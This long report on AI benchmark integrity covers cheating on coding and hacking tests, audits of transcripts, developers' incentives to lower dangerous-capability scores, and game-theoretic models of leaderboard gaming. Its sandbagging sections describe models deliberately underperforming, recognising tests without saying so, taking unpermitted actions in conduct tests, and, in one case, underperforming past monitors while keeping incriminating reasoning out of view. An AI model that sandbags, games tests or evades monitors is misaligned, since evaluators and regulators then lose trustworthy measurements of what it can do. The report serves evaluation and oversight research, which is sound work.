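A month earlier, METR had found how much a score can depend on how cheating is treated. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested it on more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

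The same three calculations are possible with Dreadnode's data. Let *s* be the number of clean passes in *n* runs, *c* the number of cheated passes and *f* the number of failed runs that involved cheating. The raw score is (*s* + *c*)/*n*. Counting cheating as failure gives the audited score, *s*/*n*. Discarding every run with cheating gives *s*/(*n* − *c* − *f*), which is 132/339 for Dreadnode's runs without an instruction.

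| Treatment of cheating | Dreadnode, 22 models | METR, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as success | 41.5% | over 270 hours |
| Counted as failure | 26.1% | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 38.9% | 71 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of its three figures reliable. Discarding the cheated runs works only if models cheat about equally on easy and hard tasks. In METR's test, discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

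Developers should publish both the raw and the audited score, along with the number of cheated runs and the instructions the model received. The raw score includes credit for answers the model looked up, while the audited score can make a capable model look weak, as it did with Opus 4.8. If the two scores differ widely, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp.

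Kouremetis and colleagues read reports from the seven developers in their study. Four had evaluated hacking ability, and none of those four mentioned checking the results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a nearly perfect Cybench score for Claude Opus 4.6. On Dreadnode's subset of Cybench, the model passed 20 of 23 tasks, 15 of them without cheating. For its next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated runs from its coding scores but did not apply the same check to its hacking scores.

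The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, is a better example. Poolside found that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to cheating. It repaired the test environments that leaked solutions and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' makers. It then used a language model and human reviewers to search all its models' runs for cheating, and found no significant amount. Outsiders must rely on Poolside's account of that search, but they can use the repairs.

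### Who should read the transcripts?

An auditor has to examine what a model did and can't rely on the model's own account. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often didn't mention cheating.

Dreadnode's runs came to about 168,000 messages, too many for people to read closely. Its language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models under test. It doesn't seem to have favoured Anthropic's models, since the six tested had the highest rate of cheating without an instruction, at 44.2%.

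People can check such a judge by reading a random sample of the transcripts it marked clean. If they read 100 and find no cheating, the true rate among the rest is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce at least one case in 100 transcripts about 95% of the time. AISI goes further and reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, but it warns that this slows its work and that evaluators may not have time for it if companies release models faster.

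The developer has the most complete records of a model's cheating but also the most to lose from counting it honestly. Terminal-Bench partly relies on its users to spot cheating after a result appears, so they need to see what the agents did. Publishing transcripts would reveal a secret benchmark's questions, and transcripts of a hacking test might teach people to attack real systems. In those cases an outside evaluator could read the transcripts in confidence.

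METR had this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning. But OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication and to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR made no changes it considered problematic, and warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

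## When does a low score pay, and has anyone sandbagged?

High benchmark scores usually bring the rewards. A low score helps a developer only where someone imposes burdens on more capable models, as governments and developers have begun to do with models that could help people break into networks or make weapons. Those burdens give developers a motive for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model may also sandbag without its developer's knowledge. Nobody seems to have caught an AI developer lowering a score on purpose. Models have underperformed on purpose, but mostly in tests that researchers designed to see whether they would.

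### What a high score can cost

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which models belong in this group. The Act also presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever its scores. But the developer may argue that its model is an exception, and low scores would be the obvious evidence.

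OpenAI and Anthropic have also set thresholds for their own models. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" in cybersecurity and biology, and added safeguards to match. The next level up in cybersecurity is "Critical", which OpenAI defines as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Models at this level need further safeguards before release, according to SecurityWeek.

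Anthropic's scale for chemical and biological weapons has two levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The safeguards are expensive. OpenAI monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Anthropic admits that the filters on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, block some harmless requests. Customers whose requests are blocked may go elsewhere. A developer avoids these costs if its model stays under the threshold. But a company that wanted a lower rating wouldn't necessarily have to sandbag. Developers write these rules, run most of the tests and interpret the results, so the company could read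 an ambiguous result in its own favour.

In June 2026 the most capable models began to face US government restrictions that the companies did not control. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. It also reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 at first only as a limited preview. OpenAI says it did this at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare thinks the result amounts to one.

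Nineteen days without two flagship products is a serious loss for a company that sells access to models. A lower benchmark score might not have prevented it, because officials can also judge a model by its maker's reputation or by what people report doing with it. If the government doesn't say what level of ability will bring a delay, a developer can't know how low to aim. A published threshold would create a much stronger motive to score low. If safeguards became compulsory at 50% on some hacking test, the best score for a developer would be 49%, which is nearly as impressive as 51% and avoids the cost of the safeguards.

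### A hacking score that sells and restricts

A model's hacking ability can attract both customers and restrictions. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The first such network that a model completed, in April, was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a way in. AISI says Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route.

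| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78%.

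Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the conditions were favourable, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model. This is still the right way for a regulator to test, because safeguards can fail and a score with them on wouldn't separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow.

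AISI said its results supported OpenAI's own view that both models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had been advertising similar results since September, although a company afraid of restrictions might have wanted to avoid them. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. On the harder ExploitGym, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%.

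Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, anticipated this in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, which argues that alarming results help developers because a model that could be dangerous must also be powerful. Journalists also like such results, so evaluations end up "between burden and boost". When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass a particular evaluation before release, and the boost had little downside for developers. The events of June and July 2026 made the burden heavier, but OpenAI evidently still thought it worthwhile to publish a perfect hacking score two months later.

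Hacking ability also has lawful buyers. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to power Claude Security, a product that scans companies' code for flaws and suggests repairs. A low score on a hacking test would be bad publicity for the product. Few lawful customers would pay for the ability to make weapons, so developers should be more tempted to sandbag tests of it, although many of the underlying skills in biology and chemistry also sell.

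### The Volkswagen comparison

People who worry about sandbagging by developers often bring up Volkswagen. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

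An AI developer could in principle do something similar with a test for dangerous abilities. The model would look harmless to the evaluator but show customers its full ability.

But Volkswagen hid pollution, which its customers weren't paying for and couldn't see, while an AI developer would be hiding an ability it hopes to sell. Customers who find that a model can break into a network will write about it publicly, where officials can read it. This protection against sandbagging is weaker for abilities that hardly any customer tries to use, and absent for models that a company keeps for its own research.

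It was also easier to prove the case against Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University had driven the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the law set a limit in grams per mile. No instrument measures a model's latent capability, the underlying ability that a score is supposed to reveal. Evaluators can only ask the model to do the task. If it fails, they have to work out whether it lacked the ability, held back or was not tested fairly. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so investigators could look for the code and the people who had ordered it. But a model may hold back because of something it learned in training that nobody at the company intended.

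### Has a developer ever lowered a score?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer deliberately lowering a model's score on a capability test. The closest case involved paying customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its system card, the safety document released with a new model, disclosed a hidden restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the wording: Anthropic would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who used Fable 5 to build another AI model could silently get a less capable one instead.

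Researchers objected loudly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic first defended the policy as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", according to an earlier Fortune report (2026). By the next day it had apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. It recorded the change in the system card's changelog on June 11.

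This was not sandbagging, because Anthropic was restricting what people could do with the model, not trying to make it look weak. It had also announced the policy, though deep inside a document that few customers read. But an outside evaluator who tested Fable 5's research skills through the public service in those two days could have recorded a low score without knowing why. Even a visible restriction can make a score hard to interpret. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with all its filters on, the older Opus 5 took over after blocked requests about biology or AI research, and Opus 4.8 took over after blocked requests about hacking. A single benchmark score from such a system may therefore reflect the work of two models.

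A developer can also openly make a model worse at something. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model was weaker at hacking partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. It was also weaker in Anthropic's own tests, where Mythos 5.1 beat it on almost every hacking evaluation. Opus 5's low scores are accurate, and a rule that led more companies to avoid such training would be working as intended. But an outsider who sees only the low score can't tell whether the developer left the ability out or hid it.

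### Low scores from half-hearted tests

A score is more likely to be too low because nobody tried very hard to raise it than because of sandbagging. Agents do better when they can work on a task for longer, but most evaluations set a limit. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changed how capable the models looked, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. With a low limit, an evaluator can miss a dangerous ability completely.

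Testing a model too few times can also make it look less capable than it is. AISI's April test was a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If the model's true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing none succeed, and might have reported that no model could complete the attack.

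Refusals can lower a score too. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test made up of them. Anthropic avoids this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version trained without refusals. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in some of its biology tests. That gives a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, but it can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a later model that refuses more often will seem to know more biology.

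A developer can under-test a model without meaning to, though one that expects a high score to bring restrictions has little reason to test harder. A company might spend three months tuning its harness for a coding benchmark it wants to win, then give the same model one attempt at each task on a hacking test, with default settings and a small budget. Both scores would be accurate for the conditions used, and the company might even publish those conditions. Outsiders couldn't fairly call the hacking score sandbagging without evidence that it was deliberate, but they could compare the effort put into each test. If the company allowed ten times as many tokens and attempts on the coding benchmark, its low hacking score would deserve little weight, whatever the motive.

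### Can a model underperform on purpose?

A model can sandbag on request, as Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). They told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models did, while still doing well on harmless questions. The team also trained models to hide a particular ability from anyone without a password, and to aim for a given score. In every case the models were doing what people had told or trained them to do. The experiments showed that a dishonest developer could sandbag selectively, and that a model with its own reasons to do so might be able to as well.

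Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 for sandbagging in 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than the earlier o3, and the goals Apollo had written into the model's instructions made a significant difference. Underperforming to achieve a goal is more worrying than underperforming because of an instruction to do so, but Apollo had supplied both the goal and the threat of losing capabilities.

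Apollo's earlier *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus deliberately did badly on arithmetic even when the researchers gave them no goal. The researchers still supplied a threat, because in their scenario a high score would trigger unlearning, a procedure that removes knowledge from a model.

### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

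*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice a model sandbagging. The study used two teams of three or four people, most of whom worked at AISI. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other team had to identify the versions trained to underperform.

A model counted as a sandbagger only if its score on some test rose by at least 10 percentage points when the first team unlocked its hidden ability, which showed that the ability was there. Honest models could score no more than five points below the original, but the first team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. To win, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was one and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was, and it had to give evidence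 that a referee could follow.

In the first phase the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple statistical tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but also accused all three honest models, so they classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Calling all five honest would have classified three correctly.

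Reading transcripts and changing the prompts were the least reliable methods. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but they also flagged some models that behaved oddly without sandbagging. Training was the most useful method, because every sandbagging model regained its full performance after training on a single correct example of the task.

However, training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, much as it improved unpractised models in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. An evaluator who sees a score jump after training therefore can't conclude that the model had been sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues note that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and removing it may be enough. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs the higher score and can investigate the reason for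 the lower one later.

The exercise involved one base model and one group of investigators, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues explain why real cases could be easier or harder. The first team had trained the behaviour directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have caught them. But a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might resist training better than these did.

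### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers have since made sandbagging checks a regular part of their system cards. In April, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and found it was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag on any of a standard set of tasks. In one test that gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. But in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to do badly, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). A model that suspects it is being tested for sandbagging has a good reason to answer properly, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would do if it suspected nothing.

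In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted and adjust its behaviour, the trade outlet Forkast reports. The only reassurance is that its guess about what the test measured was completely wrong in about 70% of those samples.

To look for sandbagging in tests of real dangerous abilities, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 800 Mythos 5.1 transcripts, 500 from tests related to chemical and biological weapons and 300 from hacking tests. The grader gave none more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The one transcript it marked as strange had broken down into gibberish.

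This check is good evidence against careless sandbagging on any scale that matters. To lower its score by ten points, a model would have to fail on purpose in at least a tenth of the tasks, or about 80 of the 800 transcripts. If the grader noticed only one case in ten, and caught or missed each case independently, it would overlook all 80 only about 0.02% of the time (0.9⁸⁰). But the misses may not be independent, because a disguise that fools the grader once will probably fool it every time. The grader also had only the transcripts, which had misled Taylor's investigators too. Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight" and concedes that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment.

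Anthropic has a tool that could in principle reveal thoughts a model doesn't write down. It translates the model's internal activity into sentences, which a second model compares with what the first one wrote. In transcripts mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the tool's output suggested that the model sometimes thought it was in a test without saying so. In some of these cases it behaved well, and in others it knowingly did what the test was meant to catch. These were tests of conduct, and the model failed them by complying with requests it should have refused or taking actions it had no permission for. Anthropic didn't regard these failures as signs of serious misalignment. It ran the tool mainly on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, and the sandbagging audit didn't use it.

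OpenAI reported that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being noticed. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

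### Present danger or laboratory result?

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that current models probably couldn't sandbag without being caught by basic monitoring. Nine months later, OpenAI had a model that could, at least when researchers pushed it to. People who think sandbagging is already a problem can also point out that models often recognise a test, sometimes without writing that down. If a model can recognise a test and hide that it is failing on purpose, a clean audit is weak evidence that it didn't sandbag.

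That argument shows that a model could sandbag without being caught, but it gives no reason to think that one has. Most of the evidence on how models behave unprompted points the other way. Training rewards success, so when models cheat on benchmarks, as the Hugging Face agents did, they nearly always do it to get a higher score. Dangerous-capability scores have also been rising fast, which is hard to reconcile with widespread sandbagging. A model that scores 100% on ExploitBench or breaks into Zero Energy in every run can't be hiding a higher success rate on that test, although it may be able to work faster than it did.

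In the published cases where a model clearly underperformed on purpose, researchers had instructed or trained it to do so, or had placed it in a scenario that made failure useful. On this evidence, sandbagging by models is still mainly a laboratory result, and there is no good reason to think it has distorted a published benchmark ranking. The danger is greatest where a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. A single undetected case there could matter a great deal, and the company and the model might even share an incentive to keep the score low.

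Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers in such cases train the model on correct examples of the task before accepting a low result. This should take little effort, since one example was enough in their exercise. But an outside evaluator can do this only if the company allows it to train the model, and someone has to supply the examples. Examples of the most dangerous tasks may be too dangerous to write down, and there may be nobody able to write them for tasks beyond any human expert.

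## What does game theory predict about honest benchmarking?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It suits leaderboards because a developer's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. Since 2025, researchers have published several formal models of benchmark competition. Some predict a stable outcome and others an endless race, mostly because the researchers made different assumptions about what a tiny lead is worth.

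### When does overtaking pay?

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, give each developer *i* a model with latent capability θ*ᵢ*. The developers know one another's capabilities, but the benchmark's designer does not. Each developer can also put effort *eᵢ* into training for this one benchmark, and its score *v*(θ*ᵢ*, *eᵢ*) depends on both. Its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the effort:

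*Uᵢ* = *R*(rank of *i*) − *c*(*eᵢ*).

The reward stands for whatever a higher rank brings, such as users or publicity. Chen and colleagues assume that effort has diminishing returns and that each extra unit costs at least as much as the last. They also assume that catching up with a stronger model doesn't get easier for a weaker one as the target score rises.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per developer, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each developer picks a definite level of effort rather than randomizing. Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible pure-strategy equilibrium is one in which no developer puts any effort into gaming and the ranking follows capability. The developer in last place gets the same reward however much effort it makes, so it makes none. The developer above it can then keep its place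 without any effort, so it makes none either, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking.

This honest outcome is stable only if, for every rank *r* from second place down,

*c*(*eᵣ*) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ,

where *eᵣ* is the effort that the developer at rank *r* would need to overtake the model just above. In words, overtaking must cost at least as much as the higher rank is worth. If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

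Suppose company A has a better model than company B, and B would have to spend $6 million on benchmark training to overtake it. If first place is worth $5 million more than second, B would lose $1 million by overtaking, so neither company spends on benchmark training. If first place is worth $10 million more, B would gain $4 million by overtaking. But A could then spend a little to retake the lead, and B would have wasted its money. B would therefore do better not to spend. Once B gave up, A would do better to stop spending too, which would again give B a reason to try to overtake.

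The paper's abstract states more broadly that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, but the theorem covers only pure strategies, and only leaderboards on which the condition fails. If the two companies can randomise their spending, the $10 million example has an equilibrium. If A's head start is worth $6 million of training however much the two companies spend, then in equilibrium each company spends nothing 60% of the time. Otherwise, A spends a random amount up to $4 million, and B spends a random amount between $6 million and $10 million. The worse model comes first 32% of the time. On average, B gains nothing, and A is $4 million worse off than if neither company had spent anything.

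The theorem implies that gaming is most tempting when a higher rank is worth a lot and the models are close together. Chen and colleagues expect this on saturated benchmarks and on very hard ones where every model scores badly. Some passages in the paper instead attribute the instability to small differences in reward between ranks, which contradicts the theorem. No one can yet check the theorem's condition on a real leaderboard, because no published study seems to have measured what a rank is worth.

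### If a small lead earns a small reward

In this model, a developer that moves ahead by a hundredth of a point collects the whole reward for the higher rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead uses a reward that changes smoothly. A developer's reward is its expected share of wins in head-to-head comparisons, so a tiny lead raises it only slightly above one half.

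They prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium then exists if returns on investment diminish fast enough. Suppose the chance of winning follows the logistic curve that Arena uses for its ratings, and a company that invests *x* gets a capability of *a* log(1 + *x*). The condition holds for any *a* up to 1. Each company invests until the extra wins from another dollar would be worth less than a dollar.

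This result concerns stability, not honesty, because investment in this model improves real capability in areas such as coding or science, and developers have no option to game the benchmark. It does show that the endless race in the first model depends heavily on the all-or-nothing reward. If buyers treated a one-point lead as a near tie, developers would have less incentive to overtake each other.

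Raman and colleagues also looked at data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, though they kept some of their strengths. The top of the ranking became more crowded over time. Users may welcome that, but in Chen and colleagues' model, closely matched models are easier to overtake, so crowding would make gaming more attractive.

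### Training every model before the test

A benchmark's designer usually can't control how much first place is worth, but may be able to make overtaking harder. Under *tune-before-test*, the evaluator trains every model on the same task-specific material before scoring it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with MMLU. A developer that has already trained its model for the test gains little, because its rivals' models get such training too.

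The method relies on diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which a rescaled score rises with log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of training steps. Going from 0 to 18 steps multiplies 1 + *e* by 19. A model that has already had 3,000 steps would need about 54,000 more for the same improvement.

The researchers estimated the effect on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, using five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. Without tune-before-test, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would be enough to change the ranking. If every model first received 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more. This is well above 54,000 (18 times 3,000), presumably because the larger models also gained more from the same training.

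No model in the study trained for more than 3,000 steps, so the second figure relies on extending the fitted curves to about 130 times that length. The figure is more reliable as evidence that overtaking becomes very hard than as an estimate of how hard.

Far less tuning may be enough to remove the temptation. In one example, Chen and colleagues suppose that a higher rank is worth 1,000 training steps to a developer that could catch up in 13.7. They estimate the tuning needed as

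(1000/13.7)^0.33 ≈ 4 steps,

or 32 examples. The exponent compares how quickly the two models learn, and 0.33 means that the weaker one learns a third as fast. Close rivals from different companies might learn at nearly the same rate. With an exponent of 1, the same formula gives about 73 steps, which is still cheap.

**How realistic is the test?** Chen and colleagues used one model family and treated a model's size as a measure of its capability. Each model was at least twice the size of the next one down, and on HellaSwag the smaller models couldn't catch up however long they trained. Leading companies' models are probably much closer in ability, which would make overtaking easier than in this experiment. The researchers repeated it on eight other benchmarks, where their assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies.

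Broader evidence suggests that equal preparation makes rankings more consistent. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, with and without fine-tuning on each benchmark's training data. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. With fine-tuning, the average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

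Rankings could also agree more because fine-tuning erased real differences between the models. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Among models without instruction training, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning also tended to do better on the benchmarks after it. The scores after fine-tuning therefore seem to reflect differences the models already had. But the team excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models not improving, so the method may work less well in general than these results suggest.

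It also needs suitable training material. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, and the AIME mathematics competition has no official training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the researchers used to prepare the model.

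That paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that requires only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the most common one among its own attempts. With this method, the choice of example changed accuracy by less than a point. Several mathematics models had outscored their base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared after equal preparation. Some models trained on the output of a stronger model kept an advantage, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference between models.

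Neither method works on a closed model unless the company helps the evaluator train it or offers a fine-tuning service. Zhang and colleagues studied 61 models, all of them open-weight and none with more than 14 billion parameters. Most customers use a model as the company released it, so they would still want its ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method as a complement to ordinary testing.

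### What if cheats can get caught?

Developers in the model of Chen and colleagues pay for training but never damage their reputations. In the report on their French-English models, Godey and colleagues include a simpler game in which training on test data can lead to exposure. Each developer chooses a contamination level *c* between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

*u* = *m*(*c* − *c̄*) − α*c* − β*p*(*c*) − γ,

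where *c̄* is the other developers' average level. The first term is the advantage from being more contaminated than the rest. The second is the harm that contamination does to the model's general quality. The third is the penalty for exposure, β, times its probability, *p*(*c*). The last is a fixed cost that only contaminated models pay.

Suppose *m* = 10, α = 4, β = 10, γ = 0.5 and *p*(*c*) = *c*². Whatever the others do, a developer does best at a contamination level of *c* = 0.3, where it earns 0.4 more than it would by staying clean. Everyone therefore chooses 0.3, so nobody gains an advantage, and each developer is 2.6 worse off than if all had stayed clean. If the penalty β doubles to 20, the best contaminated choice earns 0.05 less than staying clean, so everyone stays clean.

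Unlike in the contest for rank, the players in this game settle on a definite level of cheating, because cheating slightly more brings only a slightly larger advantage. Godey and colleagues think developers probably gain from contamination at present. In their view, the field values benchmark scores more than good writing, and no method reliably detects mild contamination. They have no measurements of the four constants, so the game shows what would deter contamination but not how common it is.

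The researchers' own conduct is modest evidence that the incentive is real. They decided not to remove test questions from their training data because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers hadn't done so either. They were publicly funded and gave their models away, so a company with a product to sell would presumably feel more pressure.

### How many datasets must a cheat train on?

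Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of datasets, which should make them harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder by treating the leaderboard as an election. The models are the candidates, and each dataset is a voter who ranks them. Training a model on a dataset's test questions corresponds to bribing one voter to rank that model first.

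The number of subjects a developer must train on to reach first place depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. The simplest rule is to average them. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points across 57 subjects, a total of 285 points, and scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects. Training on those five could raise each score to 100%, a total gain of 300 points, which would put the model in first place.

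A mean win rate is harder to manipulate this way. It is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Raising a score from 40% to 100% on one dataset improves the win rate no more than just passing the best rival there. Gordienko and colleagues also tested the median score and a pairwise majority rule, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the datasets.

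For each model, they calculated the smallest number of datasets it would need to reach first place. The table shows the median across all models. The MMLU results cover 22 models and come from HELM, a collection of tests that Stanford researchers run. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks for which Hugging Face's leaderboard had results from 4,507 models.

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
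|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Stronger models need to train on fewer subjects to come first. When models are ranked by average MMLU score, three of the 22 (14%) could come first by training on five subjects or fewer, including the current leader, which needs none. Under mean win rate, only the leader (5%) could.

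The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast for every large case. This offers little protection in practice, because the team solved its own cases exactly with standard software.

The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions that affect the counts in opposite directions. It gives the cheat a perfect score on every dataset it trains on, which tends to understate how many datasets it needs. It also assumes that scores on the other datasets stay the same. But Garlic, the model that Godey and colleagues contaminated on purpose, also did well on benchmarks they had left out of the last stage of training. If that is typical, a cheat would need fewer datasets than the table suggests.

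Mean win rate has its own disadvantages. Adding a model to the comparison can reverse the order of two others, and tiny differences in score can have a large effect. HELM's organisers therefore switched to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, which by this analysis made that leaderboard easier to rig.

### Why an evaluator might hide the syllabus

A developer can also respond to a benchmark by neglecting everything it doesn't test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator who wants AI to be good at every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others, perhaps from its own private tests, and chooses which tasks to train its model on before release.

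If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list, there are circumstances in which the model that is best for the developer is worse for society than another it could have built. This would be true even if no test questions leaked.

Their remedy is to keep the list secret and test the model on a task drawn at random. The developer then trains for whatever it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of. The loss to society is at most

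4*B* × TV(μ, π),

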